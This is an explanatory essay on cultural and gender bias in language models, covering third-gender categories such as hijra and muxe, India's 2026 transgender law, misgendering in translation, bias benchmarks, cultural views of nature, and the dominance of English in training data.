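The researchers had one model, mT0-xxl, write 100,800 short texts about Hindus and Muslims who differed in sex, marital status and number of children. The texts were stories, to-do lists, and descriptions of hobbies and values. They translated the texts into English and searched them for 923 words that literature on the region links to expectations and stigma, giving extra weight to words distinctive of a particular group.

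To-do lists differed most between the sexes. Women's lists featured words such as "clean", "chore" and "housewife", while men's were only weakly associated with "responsibility". In stories, divorced and widowed women were associated with "lose" and "home", and single men with "lonely". Instructing the model to remove bias by religion, gender, marital status and number of children helped slightly in the Dravidian languages of southern India but not noticeably in Hindi, Urdu and the other Indo-Aryan languages.

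The associations are believable, but the overall bias scores are less so. The word list draws on research about how South Asian societies stigmatise women, so it may contain more words that suit texts about women. It also counts ordinary words such as "happy" and "family" regardless of context. The model dates from 2022 and is far weaker than current chatbots. The results show that a model can reproduce local expectations of women, but they don't show that Claude or GPT still does.

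Newer models have a different problem in English. *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (UW News, 2026) describes a study in which University of Washington researchers had six models continue a children's story about a talking animal that announces it must go somewhere. Across 23,800 completions, 57% of the animals were neutral or had no stated gender, 41% were male and 2% were female, so about 95% of the animals with a gender were male. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the highest share of female characters, at 4%, and GPT-5.1 the highest share of male ones, at 65%. Cats were female more often than any other animal, at 7%.

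*A Systematic Analysis of Biases in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mao and Cambria, 2025) found that World Values Survey answers from versions of GPT, Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek were slightly closer to women's values than to men's, which would not have predicted the story study's results. Melanie Walsh, the story study's senior author, suspects that developers encourage neutral wording to avoid gender bias, and that this has mostly displaced female characters. Her hypothesis would explain the many neutral animals, but not why the rest are nearly all male. Human habits might explain that, since 1,300 people who completed similar stories also made every kind of animal male more often than female.

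## Gender categories beyond man and woman

Most research on gender bias in language models uses only two gender categories. Of the 106 studies covered by *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models* (2025), 72 used only male and female, and 8 included transgender people. Yet many societies have a long-established word for people who are neither men nor women in the usual sense. These words differ in meaning, and none has a close English equivalent.

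### Hijra, fa'afafine, muxe and bakla

Hijra live mainly in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh. Most were born male, and some have intersex variations (bodies that don't fit the usual male or female pattern). They usually dress as women. A newcomer joins through a special form of kinship, by becoming the disciple of a guru, a senior hijra who belongs to one of several lineages. The disciple owes the guru obedience and a share of any earnings, and the guru offers protection and a home.

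The anthropologist Serena Nanda, who worked with hijra in India in the 1980s, described how they bless newborn babies and newly married couples. Families pay them, partly for fear of a curse. Hijra told Nanda that their power to bless and curse came from renouncing sex, ideally through an operation to remove the penis and testicles. Hijra often don't meet this ideal. Gayatri Reddy found that many hijra in Hyderabad made their living from sex work, which earned them less respect than giving blessings. In Bangladesh, Adnan Hossain met hijra who had never had the operation, including some with wives and children.

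"Transgender" is a poor translation of "hijra", because a hijra may not identify as a woman, and a trans woman with an office job and no guru is not a hijra. "Gay" is worse, because it leaves out the guru, the ritual and the household.

Hijra have some power because people fear their curses, but they have little security. *Facebook Promotes More Harassment* (Nova and DeVito, 2021) reports that people in Bangladesh use "hijra" as a taunt for men they consider unmanly, and that many hijra turn to begging or sex work because few employers will hire them. Government estimates put their number at about 10,000, while a hijra rights group estimates 100,000.

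In Samoa, some boys grow up as fa'afafine, a word that means "in the manner of a woman". This requires no initiation or operation. Relatives typically notice that a boy prefers girls' company and chores, and begin to call him fa'afafine. Many fa'afafine later help to care for their parents and their siblings' children. Their partners are usually men whom other Samoans regard as ordinary men, so Samoans don't usually see the two as a gay couple. Fa'afafine have a recognised place in families and churches, but until 2013 it was a crime under Samoan law for a man to impersonate a woman.

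Muxe belong to the Zapotec communities around Juchitán, in southern Mexico. They were born male, and people associate them with work such as embroidering festival clothes, and with staying at home to look after ageing parents. Some dress as women and others as men. The word implies an ethnic identity, so a gay man or trans woman from Mexico City would not normally count as muxe.

In the Philippines, bakla are people born male who have a feminine identity or manner. Gamboa and Lee (2024) explain in *Filipino Benchmarks for Measuring Sexist and Homophobic Bias in Multilingual Language Models* that English speakers might call them gay, queer, non-binary or trans women. Local ideas of gender depend more on a person's role and self-expression than on the sex of their partners, so Filipino has no separate word for "straight", and a heterosexual man is called *lalaki*, a man.

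Travel writing often presents such categories as proof that other cultures are more tolerant. In *Romancing the Transgender Native* (2002), the anthropologists Evan Towle and Lynn Morgan warned that Western writers lump together very different groups under the label "third gender", treat them as timeless, and use them to win arguments at home. People with a recognised place in society may also have few choices. A family may value a muxe child largely because the child will stay and care for the parents. Muxe also face violence, including the 2019 murder of Óscar Cazorla, a founder of Juchitán's best-known muxe association. All four categories are mainly for people born male, so they reveal little about the freedom of people born female.

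### Legal recognition in South Asia

India's Supreme Court recognised a third gender in 2014 and upheld people's right to decide their own gender. A 2019 Act defined a transgender person as someone whose gender doesn't match the one assigned at birth, and named hijra as one example. Parliament has reversed much of this. An amendment in force since 25 May 2026 removed the right to a self-perceived gender identity, according to SCC Online's *What Has Changed for Transgender Persons in India?* (2026).

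The new law still recognises hijra and a few similar communities by name, along with people with intersex variations. It excludes trans men, trans women and non-binary people whose claim rests only on how they identify, as International IDEA's *Parliament adopts amendment to Transgender Persons Rights Bill* (2026) notes. In the explanation published with Lok Sabha's *The Transgender Persons (Protection of Rights) Amendment Bill, 2026* (2026), the government said the law should protect those who face exclusion "due to biological reasons". That reasoning fits hijra badly, because being hijra involves having a guru. Under the bill, a magistrate considers a medical board's recommendation before issuing an identity certificate, and it is hard to see how a medical examination could establish that relationship.

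The bill also set penalties of up to life imprisonment for abducting and injuring people to force a transgender identity on them. It set a lesser penalty for using force or "allurement" to make people present as transgender and beg. Protecting children from this is a reasonable aim. But hijra households take in young people and often live on alms, so the wording could expose gurus to false accusations.

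The law may change again, as the Supreme Court was still hearing challenges to the amendment on 2 November (Hindustan Times, *New plea in Transgender Act case before SC invites censure*, 2026). In August, the government told the court that identity cards issued under the old rules would remain valid while the court heard about 15 petitions against the amendment (The Pioneer, *Old transgender ID cards valid till law challenge decided*, 2026).

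India's neighbours have taken different routes:

- **Pakistan** passed a law in 2018 that let people register the gender they perceive themselves to be. In May 2023 the Federal Shariat Court, which reviews laws for conformity with Islam, ruled against its main provisions. Campaigners appealed, which suspended the ruling.
- **Nepal's** Supreme Court ordered the government in 2007 to recognise a third gender on the basis of self-identification. Citizenship papers now offer the category "other", but Human Rights Watch reported in 2024 that officials often demanded proof of surgery from trans people who wanted "male" or "female" instead.
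- **Bangladesh's** government recognised hijra as a separate gender in 2013, without defining who counts as one. In 2015, officials sent hijra who had applied for government jobs for medical examinations, and doctors declared that several were really men.

Language models can easily get these differences wrong. In Indian law, "transgender person" now includes hijra but excludes many people whom English speakers call transgender. A model trained before March 2026 would probably give the earlier definition, from 2019, and a newer one could still wrongly assume that the legal term has its usual English meaning.

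### Where languages mark gender

English marks a person's gender mainly in the pronouns "he" and "she" and in some nouns, such as "mother". *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies* (2021) calls gender in pronouns referential gender, because it appears when a speaker refers to someone, and gender in nouns lexical gender, because it is part of the word's meaning.

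Some languages mark gender in more places than English does. In Spanish, a tired man is *cansado* and a tired woman *cansada*. Hindi marks gender on many verbs, so speakers have to choose one even when talking about themselves. A man says *main jata hun* for "I go", and a woman says *main jati hun*. The linguists Kira Hall and Veronica O'Donovan found in the 1990s that hijra in Banaras used both forms, often choosing the feminine to show closeness and the masculine to show distance or anger. A language model that treated only one gender as correct for each hijra speaker would lose this meaning.

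Turkish, Finnish, Bengali and Filipino use the same pronoun for "he" and "she", but they can still express gender through nouns. Filipino, for example, uses *asawa* for any spouse and adds the word for "man" or "woman" only when the spouse's gender matters.

Singular "they" works in English because little else in the sentence depends on gender. A Spanish speaker who avoids "he" and "she" still has to choose between *cansado* and *cansada* for "tired", and borrowing the plural doesn't help because the ordinary plural pronouns, *ellos* and *ellas*, are also gendered. Finnish speakers don't need a neutral alternative because *hän*, which means both "he" and "she", is already neutral.

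### A Bengali doctor in English

The Bengali sentences *Tini ekjon daktar. Tini haspatale kaj koren.* mean that someone is a doctor and works in a hospital. *Tini* is a polite pronoun for a person of any gender, and the ending of *koren* ("does") also marks politeness. English pronouns can't express this politeness, and they push the translator to add a gender that isn't in the Bengali.

The translations "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor" specify a gender that the original sentence does not. "They are a doctor" avoids this, but some readers will take it to mean that the doctor is non-binary. A translator can often avoid both problems by repeating the noun: "This person is a doctor. The doctor works in a hospital." If a later sentence mentions the doctor's *swami* (husband), "she" becomes a reasonable guess.

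The choice is more delicate in *Rina ekjon hijra. Shey Dhakay thake*, where *shey* is the familiar pronoun. "Rina is a hijra. He lives in Dhaka" could be insulting, and "she" might not be the pronoun Rina would choose. "Rina is a hijra who lives in Dhaka" keeps the meaning without guessing Rina's pronoun. Replacing "hijra" with "transgender woman" would read more smoothly but change the meaning.

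In 2023, Sourojit Ghosh and Aylin Caliskan tested ChatGPT's English translations from Bengali and other languages with gender-neutral pronouns. They expected "they", but the model wrote "he" for doctors and "she" for nurses and receptionists, according to *Misgendering and Assuming Gender in Machine Translation when Working with Low-Resource Languages* (2024). In 2024, Kevin Robinson and colleagues ran a test covering 26 languages and found that every system they tried sometimes misgendered people. Both results are old for this field, and current models may well do better. The best recent evidence comes from a different task and from GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced several times.

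### Rules for avoiding misgendering in 42 languages

*A Multilingual, Culture-First Approach to Addressing Misgendering in LLM Applications* (Sitaram, de Wynter and colleagues, 2025) describes instructions, or guardrails, meant to stop a model from misgendering people when it summarises meetings. The team, most of whom worked at Microsoft, wrote a separate set for each of 42 languages and dialects, to be added to the model's prompt.

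The instructions began as a guide to inclusive writing in each language. Ten native speakers of each language rated their agreement with the guide from 1 to 5 and commented on it, and the researchers then revised the instructions. Average agreement was 4.2. It was 4.7 for English and lowest for Hebrew, at 3.4. A Croatian speaker compared the changes to fitting a jet engine to a Harley-Davidson, and a Hebrew speaker objected that adding dots or dashes to cover both genders would interrupt reading.

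German speakers disagreed about the gender star, an asterisk that makes a noun such as *Schüler\*innen* ("pupils") cover all genders. The revised instructions tell the model to use it sparingly, and only if the user already has. This is a sensible compromise because the model follows the user's choice on a politically disputed usage instead of picking a side itself.

To test the instructions, Sitaram and colleagues had GPT-4o write 20 meeting transcripts in each language, which native speakers corrected. The meeting participants were male, female, non-binary, genderfluid or of unstated gender. GPT-4o then summarised each transcript with and without the instructions. Three native speakers per language judged the summaries in 27 of the languages and dialects.

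With the instructions, the share of summaries that assumed a gender the transcript did not give fell from 70% to 24%, with falls in nearly every language. Outright mistakes, such as calling a woman "he", fell from 26% to 14% on average, but in only about half of the languages. They rose slightly in Spanish, Hungarian, Russian and Ukrainian, but these rises could easily be chance, since each language had 20 transcripts and one bad summary changes its rate by 5 points. The overall fall in assumptions is too large to dismiss as chance.

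GPT-4o was much less reliable as a judge. Its verdicts on mistakes barely agreed with native speakers' verdicts (a kappa of 0.14, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), and it missed the rises in all four languages. An automated check would therefore have falsely reassured the developers.

### Whether neutral language is a Western import

Sitaram and colleagues report that some opponents of gender-neutral reforms reject them as Western imperialism. This is often wrong as a claim about grammar. Finnish has had a neutral pronoun in writing since 1543, and the neutral pronouns in Bengali and Turkish did not come from American activists either. The German dispute shows that a reform can also be unpopular without being foreign.

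The complaint applies more strongly to the way companies spread such reforms. The native speakers in this study commented on a corporate style guide instead of writing their own from scratch. Of the participants, 76% had training in linguistics and only 2% identified as non-binary, so the people most affected had little say. The study's categories, such as "genderfluid", are English, and none of its 42 languages and dialects are from South Asia, so it can't show whether a model would refer to a hijra in a way that hijra accept.

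### Tests on hijra and similar groups

No published test reliably shows what current chatbots say about hijra, fa'afafine or muxe. Two recent tests of bias in Bengali illustrate why. Both adapt the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), an American test that describes two people and asks which of them fits a stereotype. When the description doesn't give enough information to tell, the correct answer is "unknown", and a model that repeatedly picks the stereotyped person is biased.

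*BharatBBQ* (Tomar, Sahoo and Bhattacharyya, 2025), an Indian version of the American BBQ test in eight languages, keeps all 25 original templates on gender identity unchanged and adds three, so it still relies on American categories. *BanglaBBQ* (Gomes, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), a Bangladeshi version, removes the questions on transgender people because the American distinction between cisgender and transgender people doesn't fully fit hijra. The mismatch is real, but none of the five categories that *BanglaBBQ* adds covers hijra.

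*Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution* (2019), a study of how software links pronouns to people, tries to include hijra, muxe and fa'afafine, but it mistakenly gives the name of a Thai identity as *phuying*, the ordinary Thai word for "woman". *Gender Trouble in Language Models* (2025) found that several models gave a low probability to "two-spirit", a term some Indigenous North Americans use. The term is rare, so its low probability is weak evidence of prejudice or ignorance.

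The most direct test concerns bakla. Gamboa and Lee gave eight models pairs of Filipino sentences that differed only in whom they described, such as "bakla are a danger to children" and the same claim about men. They recorded how often each model assigned the sentence about bakla a higher probability. An unbiased model would score 50%. The average was 65%, and SEA-LION, a model built for Southeast Asia, scored highest at 85%. Gamboa and Lee suggest that models trained on more Filipino text also learn more Filipino prejudice.

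The bias scores depend heavily on which word the test uses, so they can't be a clean measure of how a model treats the people described. When the same test used *bading*, another word for the same group as *bakla*, the average fell to 48%, which would suggest no bias. One version of SEA-LION scored 73% with *bakla* and 33% with *bading*. The results are also limited because the stereotypes came from American respondents, and the test had older models choose between sentences instead of answering users.

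A better test would start with the people concerned. Morch and Braun (2026) built a German test for *Evaluating and Mitigating Anti-LGBTQ Biases in German and Multilingual Language Models* by asking 103 queer people which stereotypes they had encountered. Non-binary people were the subject of 26% of the resulting test sentences, compared with 4% in an American test that Morch and Braun also translated. The machine translation repeatedly rendered "straight" as *gerade*, which describes a line rather than a sexual orientation. In *Cross-Lingual Probing and Community-Grounded Analysis of Gender Bias in Low-Resource Bengali*, Reaj, Das Gupta and Al Noman (2026) collected accounts of gender bias in rural and low-income areas because methods designed for English worked poorly for Bengali.

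A test on hijra could combine these approaches. Hijra from several lineages and countries would write questions about membership, work and respectful forms of address, and the scoring would allow for disagreement among them. Researchers would also send chatbots ordinary requests, such as for help with a letter to a landlord, that differ only in whether the writer is a hijra, a trans woman or another woman. They would repeat the requests with other local terms, such as *kinner* in India and *khwaja sira* in Pakistan, to check that the results don't depend on one word. Native speakers would judge the replies, because GPT-4o judged misgendering poorly even in languages with far more training text than Bengali.

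## People's relation to nature

The English concept of nature excludes people, and it fits some societies about as poorly as the term "transgender" fits hijra. Societies also disagree about what people may do to animals, rivers and land. A chatbot that gives advice about a sick herd or a bare hillside therefore relies on some view of how people should relate to nature.

### Mastery, harmony and subjection

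The classic comparison is *Variations in Value Orientations* (1961), by the sociologist Florence Kluckhohn and the social psychologist Fred Strodtbeck. They argued that every society has to answer a few questions, including how people relate to nature, and that this one has only three possible answers: people can be subject to nature, live in harmony with it or master it. They expected to find all three views in every society, but thought societies would rank them differently.

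Kluckhohn and Strodtbeck tested the idea in five communities in the Rimrock area of New Mexico: Navajo, Zuni, Spanish-American, Mormon and Texan (Global IQ, *Kluckhohn & Strodtbeck's Five Value Orientations*). The communities lived near each other, so differences in climate and landscape could not easily explain differences in their answers.

Interviewers told people short stories and asked which response they agreed with. In one story, most of a man's livestock has died. The possible responses were that such losses simply happen (subjection to nature), that the man should have looked after his animals better (mastery), or that he had not lived in the right way and had fallen out of harmony with the forces of nature (harmony). Spanish-Americans tended towards subjection, Texans towards mastery and Navajo towards harmony. The harmony answer is harsher than its name suggests, because it implies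 that the man's conduct was to blame for the deaths.

Only about twenty people from each community took part, which is too few to support claims about whole nations. Textbooks on cross-cultural management still teach the three categories.

### Plants as children and animals as in-laws

The French anthropologist Philippe Descola questioned an assumption behind all three answers, that people everywhere recognise a separate "nature" to which they can relate. In the 1970s he lived with the Achuar, who live in the Amazon forest on both sides of the Ecuador-Peru border. Achuar women treat the manioc plants in their gardens as children, and men treat the animals they hunt as in-laws. The Achuar believe that most plants and animals have souls much like their own.

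In *Beyond Nature and Culture* (2005), Descola sorted societies by whether people think other beings have an inner life like theirs, and whether they think other beings have the same kind of body:

| Way of relating | Inner life | Body | Descola's main examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animism | Similar | Different | Amazonian peoples such as the Achuar |
| Naturalism | Different | Similar | The modern West |
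| Totemism | Similar | Similar | Aboriginal Australia |
| Analogism | Different | Different | China, ancient Mexico, Renaissance Europe |

In naturalism, the view in most biology textbooks, humans and dogs are made of the same kinds of cells, but dogs don't have human minds. In totemism, a group of people and a species share essential physical and mental qualities. In analogism, every being is different, and people connect beings through correspondences, for example by classifying foods and illnesses as hot or cold.

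The anthropologist Marshall Sahlins objected in 2014 that totemism and analogism are varieties of animism, since both give other beings human qualities. Another anthropologist, Tim Ingold, argued that sorting the world's peoples into a grid from the outside is itself a naturalist's way of thinking. Sahlins's objection is more damaging to the scheme, because if he is right there may be two types instead of four. Even if both objections are right, the Achuar are still a counterexample to the assumption that everyone separates people from nature.

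### Whether societies link women with nature

Ester Boserup's plough hypothesis traces women's place in the home to physical work. The anthropologist Sherry Ortner traced it to ideas about nature in her 1972 essay *Is Female to Male as Nature Is to Culture?* She began from the premise that women had lower status than men in every known society, and looked for an equally universal cause.

Ortner answered that every society values culture, meaning what people make and control, above nature. Pregnancy and breastfeeding take up much of a woman's time and energy, and caring for infants keeps her among small children who haven't yet learned the society's rules. People therefore see women as closer to nature than men are, and rank them lower. Ortner did not think that women really are closer to nature, and pointed out that they do much of the work of culture, such as teaching children to speak and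 turning raw food into meals.

Carol MacCormack and Marilyn Strathern edited *Nature, Culture and Gender* (1980), a book of replies to Ortner. Strathern wrote about the people of Mount Hagen in Papua New Guinea, who distinguish wild things from planted or domestic ones. They don't think of the domestic as conquering the wild, and they don't consistently link either one with women. Gillian Gillison described the Gimi, also in Papua New Guinea, whose men identify with the wild forest and associate women with the settlement, nearly the reverse of what Ortner's argument predicts.

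These exceptions refute Ortner's claim about every society, but not the narrower claim that many societies, including European ones, have used women's supposed closeness to nature to justify their lower status. Ortner later gave up the premise that men dominate everywhere, but still thought people in all societies have to make sense of forces they can't control.

### How children reason about animals

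Experiments show that psychologists also mistook a local way of thinking about nature for a human universal. To learn which beings a child groups together, psychologists teach the child a new fact about one and ask whether it is true of the others. In *Interpreting Asymmetries of Projection in Children's Inductive Reasoning*, Medin and Waxman (2006) give the example of a child who learns that one dog likes marshmallows and might infer that other dogs do too, and perhaps cats.

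For *Conceptual Change in Childhood* (1985), Susan Carey told children in the Boston area that a person, a dog or a bee had an unfamiliar organ inside, and then asked which other things had one. Four-year-olds readily extended the fact from people to dogs, but much less readily from dogs to people. They even thought a bug was more likely to have the organ if they had been told that a person had it than if they had been told that a bee did.

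Carey concluded that young children understand animals by comparing them with people. On this account, children need a fundamental change in their concepts before they can see humans as one animal among many.

In 2003, Norbert Ross, Douglas Medin, John Coley and Scott Atran gave a similar task to urban children and to white and Menominee children from rural Wisconsin. The Menominee are a Native American people. Only the urban children began with the human-centred pattern. Even the youngest rural children generalised by biological similarity, and thought a fact about one mammal was more likely to apply to another mammal than to an insect.

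Menominee children of all ages also reasoned from ecological relationships, as did the older white rural children. For example, a child might say that something found in bees could also be in bears, because bears eat honey. This is a sensible inference, but a psychologist who scored answers only by biological similarity would mark it wrong.

Urban children have less contact with animals, which probably explains part of the difference. The Japanese psychologist Kayoko Inagaki found that five-year-olds who had raised goldfish used what they knew about goldfish to reason about frogs. In *Experience and Cultural Models Matter*, Waxman and Medin build on work by Inagaki and Giyoo Hatano but argue that culture matters alongside experience. The Wisconsin results support this, since the two rural groups lived in similar surroundings but Menominee children began to reason ecologically at a younger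 age. Menominee children may also learn a different idea of what is alive. According to Science 2.0, the traditional Menominee idea includes rocks, water and sometimes human-made objects.

In 2010, Patricia Herrmann, Sandra Waxman and Medin found that urban children don't start with the human-centred pattern either. Five-year-olds generalised more readily from people to dogs than from dogs to people, but three-year-olds did not. Urban children therefore seem to learn the pattern between three and five, possibly from stories in which animals talk and wear clothes. A later experiment supports this explanation. Urban five-year-olds who had just read a story about humanlike bears gave human-centred answers, while those who had looked at an animal encyclopedia did not.

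Medin, Waxman and colleagues (2010) gave their conclusion in the title of their paper, *Human-centeredness is Not a Universal Feature of Young Children’s Reasoning*. One of them, Karen Washinawatok, worked for the Menominee Language and Culture Commission. The rural children's answers refute the claim that all young children reason in a human-centered way, but these children all came from one part of the United States, so their answers don't establish a new universal. Language models may repeat the error of treating human-centeredness as universal, on a larger scale, if city dwellers write most of their training text.

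### Three ways to value a river

Governments have to deal with these differences when they decide whether to dam a river or fence off a forest. The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), which advises governments on the state of nature, reviewed how people value it. Pascual, Balvanera and colleagues (2022), in *Summary for policymakers of the methodological assessment*, distinguish three kinds of value:

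- **Instrumental value** is usefulness as a means to something else, such as a river's supply of fish to eat.
- **Intrinsic value** doesn't depend on people at all. On this view, the fish deserve protection for their own sake.
- **Relational value** comes from a meaningful relationship, such as a family's attachment to the river where its ancestors lived.

One person can hold all three. Some people also see the river as part of themselves, or as a relative. New Zealand gave this idea legal force in 2017, when it recognised the Whanganui River as a legal person after a long campaign by the Māori people who live along it.

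IPBES found that 74% of studies on the value of nature focused on instrumental values, 20% on intrinsic values and only 6% on relational values. If a language model learned about rivers from this literature, its training data would contain far more about their economic benefits than about people's kinship with them.

Pascual and colleagues warn that policies to protect biodiversity for its own sake can exclude local people who depend on the land. They also recommend giving less weight to market values, which is a political judgement as well as a finding about what people care about. A chatbot that followed this recommendation could defend a forest's intrinsic value and still support evicting the people who consider it their home.

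### Whose expertise ChatGPT cited

A chatbot's environmental advice can be biased in whose facts it cites, which remedies it proposes and what relation to nature it assumes. Researchers have tested for bias in the facts and remedies, though mostly in models that are now old. They have hardly tested for bias in the assumed relation to nature, and the only direct test did not include human answers for comparison.

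The most detailed study of citations is by Danilo Urzedo and colleagues (2024). They asked ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) 30 questions about ecological restoration, which means helping damaged ecosystems recover. Ten questions were about experts, literature and projects, ten about the organisations involved and ten about techniques. They asked each question 1,000 times between June and November 2023, for a total of 30,000 answers.

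About two-thirds of the evidence on ecological restoration in ChatGPT's answers came from the United States, Europe, Canada or Australia. High-income countries appeared 7.8 times as often as low- and lower-middle-income ones. Two-thirds of the experts ChatGPT named worked in the United States, and 3.6% worked for organisations in low- and lower-middle-income countries. Indigenous and community groups received 2% of the mentions of organisations. Of the 150 experts the researchers checked, 57 had the wrong name or affiliation, or no connection with the field.

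Urzedo and colleagues counted the countries named in ChatGPT's answers and call these places its sources, but we can't tell from these counts which documents the model learned from. Some of the imbalance would also appear in an accurate answer, because many of the most cited researchers in the field are American.

For this reason, the comparison of ChatGPT's answers with national restoration pledges is more useful. Almost a quarter of the 81 countries with a pledge never appeared in the answers. ChatGPT also neglected the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Tanzania and the Central African Republic, which together plan to restore more than 16 million hectares. Someone planning a project in Tanzania would probably learn more from neighbouring countries than from Oregon, although a pledge isn't proof of expertise.

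The same group compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-4, using 20 questions and 40,000 answers. GPT-4 named fewer nonexistent experts, and the share based in the United States fell from 73% to 57%. Low-income countries still accounted for only 2% of mentions. Indigenous organisations accounted for about 10%, only slightly more than with GPT-3.5. The Indigenous share was 2% in the larger study, so it evidently depends on the questions and on how researchers classify organisations.

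These 2023 percentages may no longer hold. Current chatbots can search the web, so the sources they cite depend on a search engine as well as on training.

Recent work on Indigenous knowledge mostly does not measure what chatbots tell their users. For example, *IKTRACE* (2026) presents a method for identifying how academic papers represent Indigenous knowledge, with experts checking whether the extracts are appropriate. Mongabay reports on a proposal to base AI governance on the Navajo idea of *hózhó*, or balance and harmony, and the Māori idea of *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship.

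*IKTRACE* excludes protected and sensitive knowledge because Indigenous communities claim the right to decide who has access to it. This is a problem for attempts to correct the imbalance by adding more data, since a low share of Indigenous knowledge in a chatbot's answers may partly result from communities' own choices. A chatbot could avoid this problem by naming an Indigenous organisation that the user could contact, but ChatGPT rarely did so.

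### Tree planting and other cautious remedies

Urzedo and colleagues also found that ChatGPT's answers covered a narrow range of approaches to ecological restoration. Trees made up almost 92% of its mentions of plant types, and planting made up 46% of its mentions of restoration techniques. Savannas and drylands each made up 0.3% of its mentions of ecosystems. Planting trees on natural grassland can damage it, so this focus on trees is poor advice by any culture's standards. The answers seldom mentioned such risks, and only 2.3% of the content concerned negative effects.

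In UBC Magazine's *Is artificial intelligence bad for the environment?*, Hamish van der Ven, who studies sustainable business, describes asking four chatbots from OpenAI and Anthropic about the causes and consequences of nine environmental problems, and possible solutions. The chatbots favoured modest measures such as cleaner technology and public education. They blamed governments far more often than businesses or financial organisations, and almost never used the term "environmental justice". They often mentioned that Indigenous groups were vulnerable to climate change, but seldom said this of women or Black people.

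Van der Ven calls these patterns biases, but whether they are depends on what a good answer would contain. For instance, van der Ven objects that the chatbots avoided suggesting an end to endless economic growth. Many economists would leave that out too, because they think it is bad advice. There is better evidence that the chatbots favoured gradual reform than that they were wrong to do so. The chatbots' effect on policy is unknown. Vote Earth Now's *How AI narrows our vision of climate solutions* quotes van der Ven as saying that how widely policymakers use them is "a big question".

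*Greener Than Humans?* (Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues, 2026) compares the answers of 31 newer language models with those of 2,552 German adults to the same 17 survey questions. The questions measure feelings and thoughts about environmental problems on separate scales from 0 to 10. Nineteen models scored above the German average on both scales, and four scored below it on both. A model's size and country of origin made no clear difference, although both versions of Grok were among the six lowest.

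The models' answers were more pro-environmental than the average German's, but most were not unusually so. Of the 31 models, 22 scored within one standard deviation of the German average, a range that includes roughly two-thirds of people when answers follow a bell curve.

Although the models' answers expressed more environmental concern than the average German's, most put a lower price on carbon dioxide emissions than the German Environment Agency does. When asked what emitting a tonne costs society and what it should cost the emitter, most models gave figures between 50 and 200 euros, while the agency puts the damage at 300 euros. The agency's estimate depends on how heavily it weights harm to future generations, so a lower figure isn't necessarily a mistake.

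Kunkel and colleagues then added a role to the prompt, either for the model ("You are a CFO") or for the user ("I am a CFO"). The answers shifted towards the views the role suggested. A chief financial officer and an environmental campaigner may therefore get different advice about the same factory. The study compares the models only with people in Germany, so it can't show whether the models are greener than people in Nigeria or Indonesia.

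### Harmony as the default answer

Concern about the environment doesn't show which relation to nature a model assumes, since a fishing company and someone who considers a river a relative may both want the river clean. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) asked eight models directly about the proper relationship between humanity and the natural world, offering the three answers from Kluckhohn and Strodtbeck's scheme. All eight, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, chose harmony with nature every time.

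It is hard to say how unusual this is, because no comparable survey of people exists. The wording makes harmony the easy choice. In the subjugation option, humanity "must submit" to nature's power, while in the harmony option it should seek balance, which few people would oppose. The New Mexico interviews put the same three views into stories about dead livestock and other misfortunes, where harmony had a downside. All three options also treat humanity and nature as separate, so none fits the Achuar well.

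The preference for harmony was also less firm than the unanimous answers suggest. When the prompt told the models "You are a tax accountant", they became more likely to put human interests ahead of those of other living things. When it described an accountant who helps clients evade taxes, the models moved away from harmony and towards mastery. Tax work doesn't require any view about wildlife, so the models seem to associate an occupation with opinions beyond those related to the work.

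When Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave the models a 171-word text on mindfulness, emptiness, non-duality and care for all beings, the models became more likely to agree that nature has some form of awareness or purpose. These answers were closer to animism than their default answers, so the models can express views outside their defaults.

The study also reports that models rate the world as less "alive" than people do. The items on that scale are about whether events happen for a reason and whether the universe needs the respondent, not whether a river or a jaguar has a soul, so the result doesn't show that models reject animism. The human answers also came mostly from Americans.

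A model that chooses harmony with nature in a survey may still fail to protect a forest when it has a task to finish. *Beyond the greenwash* (2026) examines whether models keep making ecologically sound decisions under pressure, and cautions that a good score on such a test can't show how deep the disposition is.

The story about the dead livestock would be a simple way to compare what models say about nature with the advice they give. A farmer who asks a chatbot why most of the herd has died will probably get a list of diseases and a suggestion to call a vet. This is good advice, and it fits the orientation that Kluckhohn and Strodtbeck call mastery over nature.

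## How training produces the default

A common explanation for models' defaults is that they learned mainly from English text written by people in cities. The older models whose developers have published figures did learn mainly from English text. It is plausible that people in cities wrote most of it, but the evidence is indirect. The explanation is also incomplete, because developers keep shaping a model's answers after pretraining. In the open model OLMo, the preference for a few countries grew most at that later stage.

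### How much of the text is English

Much pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit organisation that archives web pages and lets anyone use them. Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, list each language's share of the October 2025 crawl next to an estimate of its speakers:

| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of the crawl |
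|---|---|---|
| English | 1,528 | 44.8% |
| Russian | 253 | 6.1% |
| Chinese | 1,184 | 5.2% |
| Spanish | 558 | 4.4% |
| Arabic | 335 | 0.65% |
| Hindi | 609 | 0.19% |
| Catalan | 9 | 0.17% |
| Hausa | 94 | 0.003% |

Hindi has nearly 70 times as many speakers as Catalan but hardly any more text in the crawl.

The models with published figures learned from a higher share of English than the crawl contains. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) cites about 93% for GPT-3, 90% for Llama 2 and nearly 90% for Claude 2. According to *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026), other languages made up 8% of Llama 3's training text, and most of the rest was English web pages, code and mathematics. Because less than half of the crawl is English, a share near 90% is largely the developers' choice.

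All of these models are old. *The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026) points out that the training data of closed models is undocumented, so we can't use the figure for Claude 2 to infer how much English today's Claude was trained on.

Common Crawl may exaggerate how much of the web is in English. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) puts English at 49.5% of websites, but OBDILCI, an observatory of languages on the internet, estimates that only 20% of web pages are in English and 19% in Chinese. Common Crawl's crawler has requested English content, which would favour the English version of a site available in several languages. In 2024 Common Crawl started a project to reduce the overrepresentation of English and asked speakers of other languages for help.

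### Which countries and which people

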